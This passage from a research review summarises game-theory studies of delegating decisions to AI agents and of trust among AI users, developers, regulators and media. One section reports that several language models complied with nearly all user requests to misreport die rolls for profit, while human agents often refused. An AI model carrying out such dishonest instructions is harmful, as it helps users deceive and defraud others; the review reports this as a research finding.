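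- **Agent design:** The 2025 agents had more settings, and each was another chance to make a mistake.

The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered. The three-option version is the closest to the 2022 design, and the results of the two are compatible, since neither found a statistically reliable difference in success. The 2025 results rule out a general claim that delegation helps groups to succeed. In the VUB's announcement of the study, Lenaerts called the idea of simply handing everything over to technology "a dangerous illusion" and said that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they design and configure their agents.

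### Cheating through a machine

In other settings, delegation makes people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine, and to about 50% when they chose the data that would train it. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15% chose full accuracy. Less explicit instructions made it easier for people to profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

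Programming an agent in the collective-risk experiments is most like giving it explicit rules, the method that led to the least cheating of the three, though still more than when people reported in person. But the incentives were different. Misreporting a die roll earned people extra money at no risk to themselves, while a selfish agent in the collective-risk dilemma may cost its owner everything they kept. So delegation could encourage people to cheat and still help them cooperate against a shared danger.

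Terrucha's more recent work is less favourable to delegation. She and Nils Köbis are comparing delegation with playing in person in four standard games, using agents that range from simple rules to large language models. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where she now works, reports that in their first results delegation increased generosity in the Dictator Game, where one person decides how much to give another, but reduced cooperation in the other three games. One of these was the Stag Hunt, which resembles the high-risk version of the collective-risk dilemma because cooperating benefits a player only if others cooperate too. Participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more money.

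That may help explain why people's willingness to delegate varies so much. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues where people wrote instructions in ordinary language, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Yet participants in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* delegated an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other person couldn't tell.

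### From fixed rules to language models

Rule-based agents are useful for studying commitment because their owners know the whole rule and nothing can change it during the game. An LLM agent, a large language model that receives the rules and makes a player's choices, may lack both features. Its user writes an instruction without knowing exactly how the model will apply it, and can often intervene during the game. An LLM agent could also adjust its last contributions to reach the target, which the 2025 agents did badly, but the Brussels experiments can't show whether it would.

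They also cannot show what it would do with a selfish instruction. Köbis and colleagues passed on participants' requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task to language models and human agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while human agents often refused, even though they lost money by refusing. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. All four models are now several generations old.

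In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues tested five newer models in the six-player collective-risk dilemma. Fernández Domingos was not among the authors. In groups of copies of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave about 20 units at every risk above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Grok 4.20 gave far more than necessary. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave at zero risk, where contributing could only lose them money.

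Several models correctly identified which choice would earn more on average, but contributed the same amount whichever it was. When told that only their own payoff mattered, three of the four models that had contributed at zero risk gave much less at that risk level. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. It is therefore hard to interpret an LLM agent's generosity as a sign of what its user wants, whereas a rule-based agent's contributions follow directly from the settings its owner chose.

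The models did adapt to each other in some ways. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when all five of its partners were copies of Grok 4.20. The hybrid-team model predicts much the same behavior from people who play with generous agents.

They also had a problem with precision. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave exactly 2 units in almost every round. Groups made up only of its copies always succeeded, but they had no margin if a partner gave less. When one Qwen3-235B agent joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded.

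Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might use to run many agents at once. The Qwen and Grok versions didn't reason step by step before answering. Stronger models may play differently, though the researchers note that reasoning models have sometimes free-ridden more in similar games.

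## Models of trust between AI users, developers and regulators

In the delegation experiments, the danger came from a group's own failure to contribute. Fernández Domingos has also helped to model the danger created by companies that build AI. In this work, a person's main decision is whether to use the companies' products.

### From an AI race to a regulated market

Some of his collaborators had modelled AI developers before he took up the subject. Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Lenaerts published a research plan in 2019 and, with Santos, *To Regulate or Not* in 2020, which models a race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, a team can pay for precautions and move one step forward, or skip them and move s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first team to finish wins a prize, but a team that skips precautions may lose everything in a disaster, with probability p. When the prize is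 very large, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, then at risks between 33% and 78%, teams would be better off if all were safe but tend to copy unsafe ones. Enforcing safety helps in that range. Below it, enforcement holds back development that would have been worth the risk to the teams.

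The race model has no users who could refuse a product and no regulators who could neglect their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) includes both. Fernández Domingos is one of its eleven authors, who produced the paper at "AI Governance Modelling", a workshop Han organised with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Fernández Domingos probably joined the group through the workshop, although he already worked with Lenaerts and Santos, two of Han's co-authors. The paper lists its authors alphabetically and doesn't specify his part, but it cites EGTtools among the sources for its method.

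### Three populations with their own interests

The model has three populations, each with two choices:

- **Users** either trust an AI system, and so use it, or stay away and get nothing. A safe system is worth b_U to them. An unsafe one is worth ε × b_U, where ε is negative if the system does more harm than good.
- **Developers** earn b_P when a user adopts their system. Making it safe costs them c_P. Unsafe developers lose u if the regulator enforces the rules.
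- **Regulators** earn b_R when a user adopts a system, for example through a tax on sales. Enforcing the rules costs them c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. They may be private audit firms with profits of their own to protect.

One user, one developer and one regulator play each game. Players then copy others in their own population, with the same bias towards higher earners as in the 2020 deadline model.

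The researchers set b_U, b_P and b_R to 4, c_P and v to 0.5, and u to 1.5. If enforcement costs 0.5 and ε is −0.5, the payoffs to the user, developer and regulator, in that order, are:

| Developer | Regulator | Users trust regardless | Users trust conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2, 2.5, 3 | −2, 2.5, 3 |
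| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −2, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose that users trust unconditionally, developers take precautions and regulators enforce the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing earns 4 instead of 3.5, so other regulators copy it. Developers then have no penalty to fear and can also earn 4 instead of 3.5 by dropping their precautions. Users now lose 2 by trusting, so they stop, and everyone ends up with nothing. A harsher penalty for developers wouldn't prevent this, because regulators never gain by imposing it.

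The preprint also lists trusting users, safe developers and idle regulators as a stable outcome under some conditions. This looks like a mistake, because a developer in that position gains 0.5 by becoming unsafe.

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer they catch. If x is the share of users who trust and y is the share of developers who are safe, the advantage of enforcing is

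x(1 − y)(b_fo − v) − c_R

This is positive only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. In the researchers' simulations, b_fo − v was 1.5, so when every user trusted, regulators gained from enforcing only if more than a third of developers were unsafe. The populations could therefore cycle: regulators enforced, developers complied, regulators lost their rewards and stopped enforcing, and developers became unsafe again. With ε at −0.5, this cycle appeared when half of the users began by trusting, half of the developers by being safe and half of the regulators by enforcing, but trust died out when only a tenth of each did. With ε at −1, trust died out from both starting points.

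### Why conditional trust changes the result

Conditional trust means using an AI system only if the regulator overseeing it is known to do its job. In the last column of the table, a regulator that stops enforcing sees its payoff fall from 3.5 to 0, because users leave. The advantage of enforcing becomes

b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y) − c_R

where x is now the share of users who trust conditionally. Even with no reward, enforcement in this example pays once about a seventh of users do so, whatever the developers choose. Conditional users lose nothing while regulators are idle, since they simply stay away, so they can become common by chance. Regulators then have a reason to start enforcing, and developers earn more by being safe (3.5) than by being unsafe (2.5). Alalawi and colleagues found that when enforcement was cheap, conditional trust led to safe development at every level of reward they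 tried.

Conditional trust wasn't enough when enforcement cost 5, because if every developer is safe, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing and nothing by staying idle. Conditional trust can even leave users worse off. If an unsafe system still has some value to them, users who trust unconditionally gain a little from it, while conditional users miss out because no regulator will enforce the rules.

The result depends heavily on regulators earning more when more users adopt AI, because only then can users punish an idle regulator by leaving. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing when users left, so conditional trust would give it no reason to enforce. The researchers chose these payoffs to represent plausible incentives and didn't measure them in any company or agency, so the threshold of one seventh is not an estimate for a real market. Regulators in the model also fine unsafe developers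 without keeping their products away from users, so a user who trusts a diligent regulator still loses 2 on meeting an unsafe developer. The fines protect users only once developers have responded to them.

Every developer in the model faces the same costs, and users can't pick a safer competitor. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully capture the race between AI companies. They suggest extending the model so that users can choose between systems and companies can move to places with looser rules.

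The authors recommended that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective, and help users tell which regulators are reliable. They also supported a register of AI models, so that users can match each evaluation to the right system. They cited the UK's AI Safety Institute as an investment worth following, but did not report that the institute or any other official body had used their model. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?*, appeared online in July 2025, in a volume of *Applied Mathematics and Computation* dated January 2026. Its abstract reports the same two remedies.

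### Who investigates and who punishes

Conditional users need to know whether a regulator does its job, and the 2024 model gives them this information for free. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth population to supply it: journalists and other commentators, who also have interests of their own. Fernández Domingos is again a co-author. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate and so always give a correct recommendation. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation by b_I and wrong ones damage it by c_w. It follows from these payoffs that investigating is worthwhile when

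(share of users who follow recommendations) × p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I

Good reporting therefore needs an audience, and it needs guesswork to be wrong often enough to hurt.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they expose an unsafe developer, users stay away and the developer earns nothing, even if no regulator acts. If they confirm that a regulator is diligent, users may still end up with an unsafe system. Investigating developers therefore protects users more directly under these payoffs. The authors conclude that media can act as a "soft" regulator where formal regulation is missing, if the costs and rewards of good reporting are right.

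The second media paper, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), removed the regulator. Users had four options: adopt everything, refuse everything, follow free media that guess at random, or pay for good media that judge developers correctly 90% of the time. Each adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer. If safety costs 0.1, developers earn more by being safe once about 31% of users follow the good media. Cooperation broke down when good media cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25.

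In this model, once most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then return, until good media become worth paying for again. The researchers also ran their equations for very large populations from more than a million starting points, and 38.6% of these led to a state in which every product was unsafe and nobody used any. But populations may be able to escape this state, since occasional random experiments were enough to do so in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers.

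Cooperation averaged 0.54 across all starting points. This figure is the average of the share of developers who are safe and the share of users who adopt, so it doesn't measure how many people use safe AI. It would be 0.5 if every developer were unsafe and every user adopted anyway. The model counts only harm to the user, not wider effects such as biased decisions about other people, and it assumes that media make honest mistakes and take no side. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues list both as limitations.

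In all these models, the people at risk depend on someone else to investigate or punish. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Fernández Domingos and Jorge Pacheco, lets them fund sanctions and vote on their use. The model concerns climate change and similar dangers rather than AI, and uses a one-round collective-risk dilemma in which at least six of eight group members must contribute. Contributors can also pay a small tax towards a local institution, which needs at least two payers. The payers vote on whether it will punish free riders or reward contributors, and a tie splits the money between the two. Without institutions, half of the groups succeeded once the risk of loss reached about 75.5%. This threshold fell to 64% with elected institutions, compared with 69.5% for institutions that only punished and 67.5%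 for those that only rewarded. Unlike the regulators in the AI models, those who pay for sanctions here share the danger, but others can still leave the payment to them. At a risk of 80%, a typical population of 70 had 52 contributors who paid no tax, 13 who did and 5 free riders. The paper cites EGTtools for an implementation of its equations, which is the clearest sign of Fernández Domingos's own contribution.

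### Language models in the players' roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos, replaced the three populations with three LLM agents: a user, a developer and a regulator. All three agents in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Their payoffs were based on the 2024 model, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5 and ε set to −0.1 or 0.2. They played either one round or ten, without communicating. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two language models in one-round games that included a commentator as a fourth player.

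The authors describe the agents as more "pessimistic" overall than the equations predict, meaning less trusting and less cooperative. But the two models often differed:

- **One round, trust regardless:** GPT-4o users mostly refused to trust. When enforcement was expensive, Mistral agents favoured trust, safety and enforcement.
- **One round, conditional trust:** GPT-4o agents became more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral agents switched to refusing trust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when it was cheap and the equations predict success.
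- **Ten rounds:** GPT-4o developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while its users trusted little throughout. Cooperation among Mistral agents dipped and then recovered.

In the version with conditional trust and cheap enforcement, the researchers also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as that of a cautious user or a strict regulator. Both models then mostly settled on no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement.

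Refusing to trust wasn't always sensible given the risks. When ε is 0.2, a user who trusts unconditionally earns at least 0.8 whatever the others do, while refusing earns nothing. GPT-4o, playing the user, still tended to refuse when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models combined the payoffs with attitudes to AI absorbed from their training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about two language models, both now outdated, than about how people or governments would behave. Buscemi and colleagues also warned against automating AI governance.

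### Trust as a decision to check less often

Users in the earlier equations decide only once whether to adopt a system, or whose advice to follow. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead had each user deal with the same developer for ten rounds and defined trust as checking less often. Fernández Domingos is one of the paper's 24 authors, but not among its six joint first or three joint last authors.

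Some users in this model always adopt the system and never check it, and others never adopt it. A third type checks every round and stops using the system if it proves unsafe. A fourth does the same until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then keeps using the system and checks only a quarter of the time. On average, this user checks 4.75 times in ten rounds. The fifth type becomes distrustful after three unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

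A developer gains 4 in each round that users adopt its AI, and making the AI safe costs 0.5 a round. When users never check, a developer stays safe only if the punishment for unsafe AI is more than 0.5. When users check, an unsafe developer makes only one sale in ten rounds and earns less than 0.4 a round, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. Users who check can therefore make safety more profitable even when the official punishment is very small.

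The researchers found three simple outcomes that can last. Users may reject unsafe AI, which is stable whenever unsafe AI would harm them. They may widely use unsafe AI if it still has some value to them and the punishment is less than the cost of safety. They may widely use safe AI if the punishment is greater than that cost. Nobody checks in this last outcome, so punishment alone sustains it, but checking helps decide which outcome the population reaches.

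It can also keep developers safe for a time when punishment is weak. In simulations with a punishment of 0.1, developers became fully safe when the cost of checking was low. When each check cost 0.5, safety repeatedly rose and fell, and at a cost of 1 it collapsed. Agents that learned by trial and error were more robust because some kept checking. Their cooperation largely survived a cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. When the agents experimented more often, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2.

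Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make AI systems cheaper to check, through accessible audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations, and should set penalties that outweigh the savings from unsafe development.

Their model is less informative about whether users should keep checking a developer that has earned their trust. Each developer is either safe in all ten rounds or unsafe in all ten, so it can't build up trust and then become unsafe, and checks after the first safe round can't reveal anything new. Punishment is also automatic whenever someone uses an unsafe system, which leaves out the main problem of the 2024 model, that regulators may have no reason to enforce the rules.
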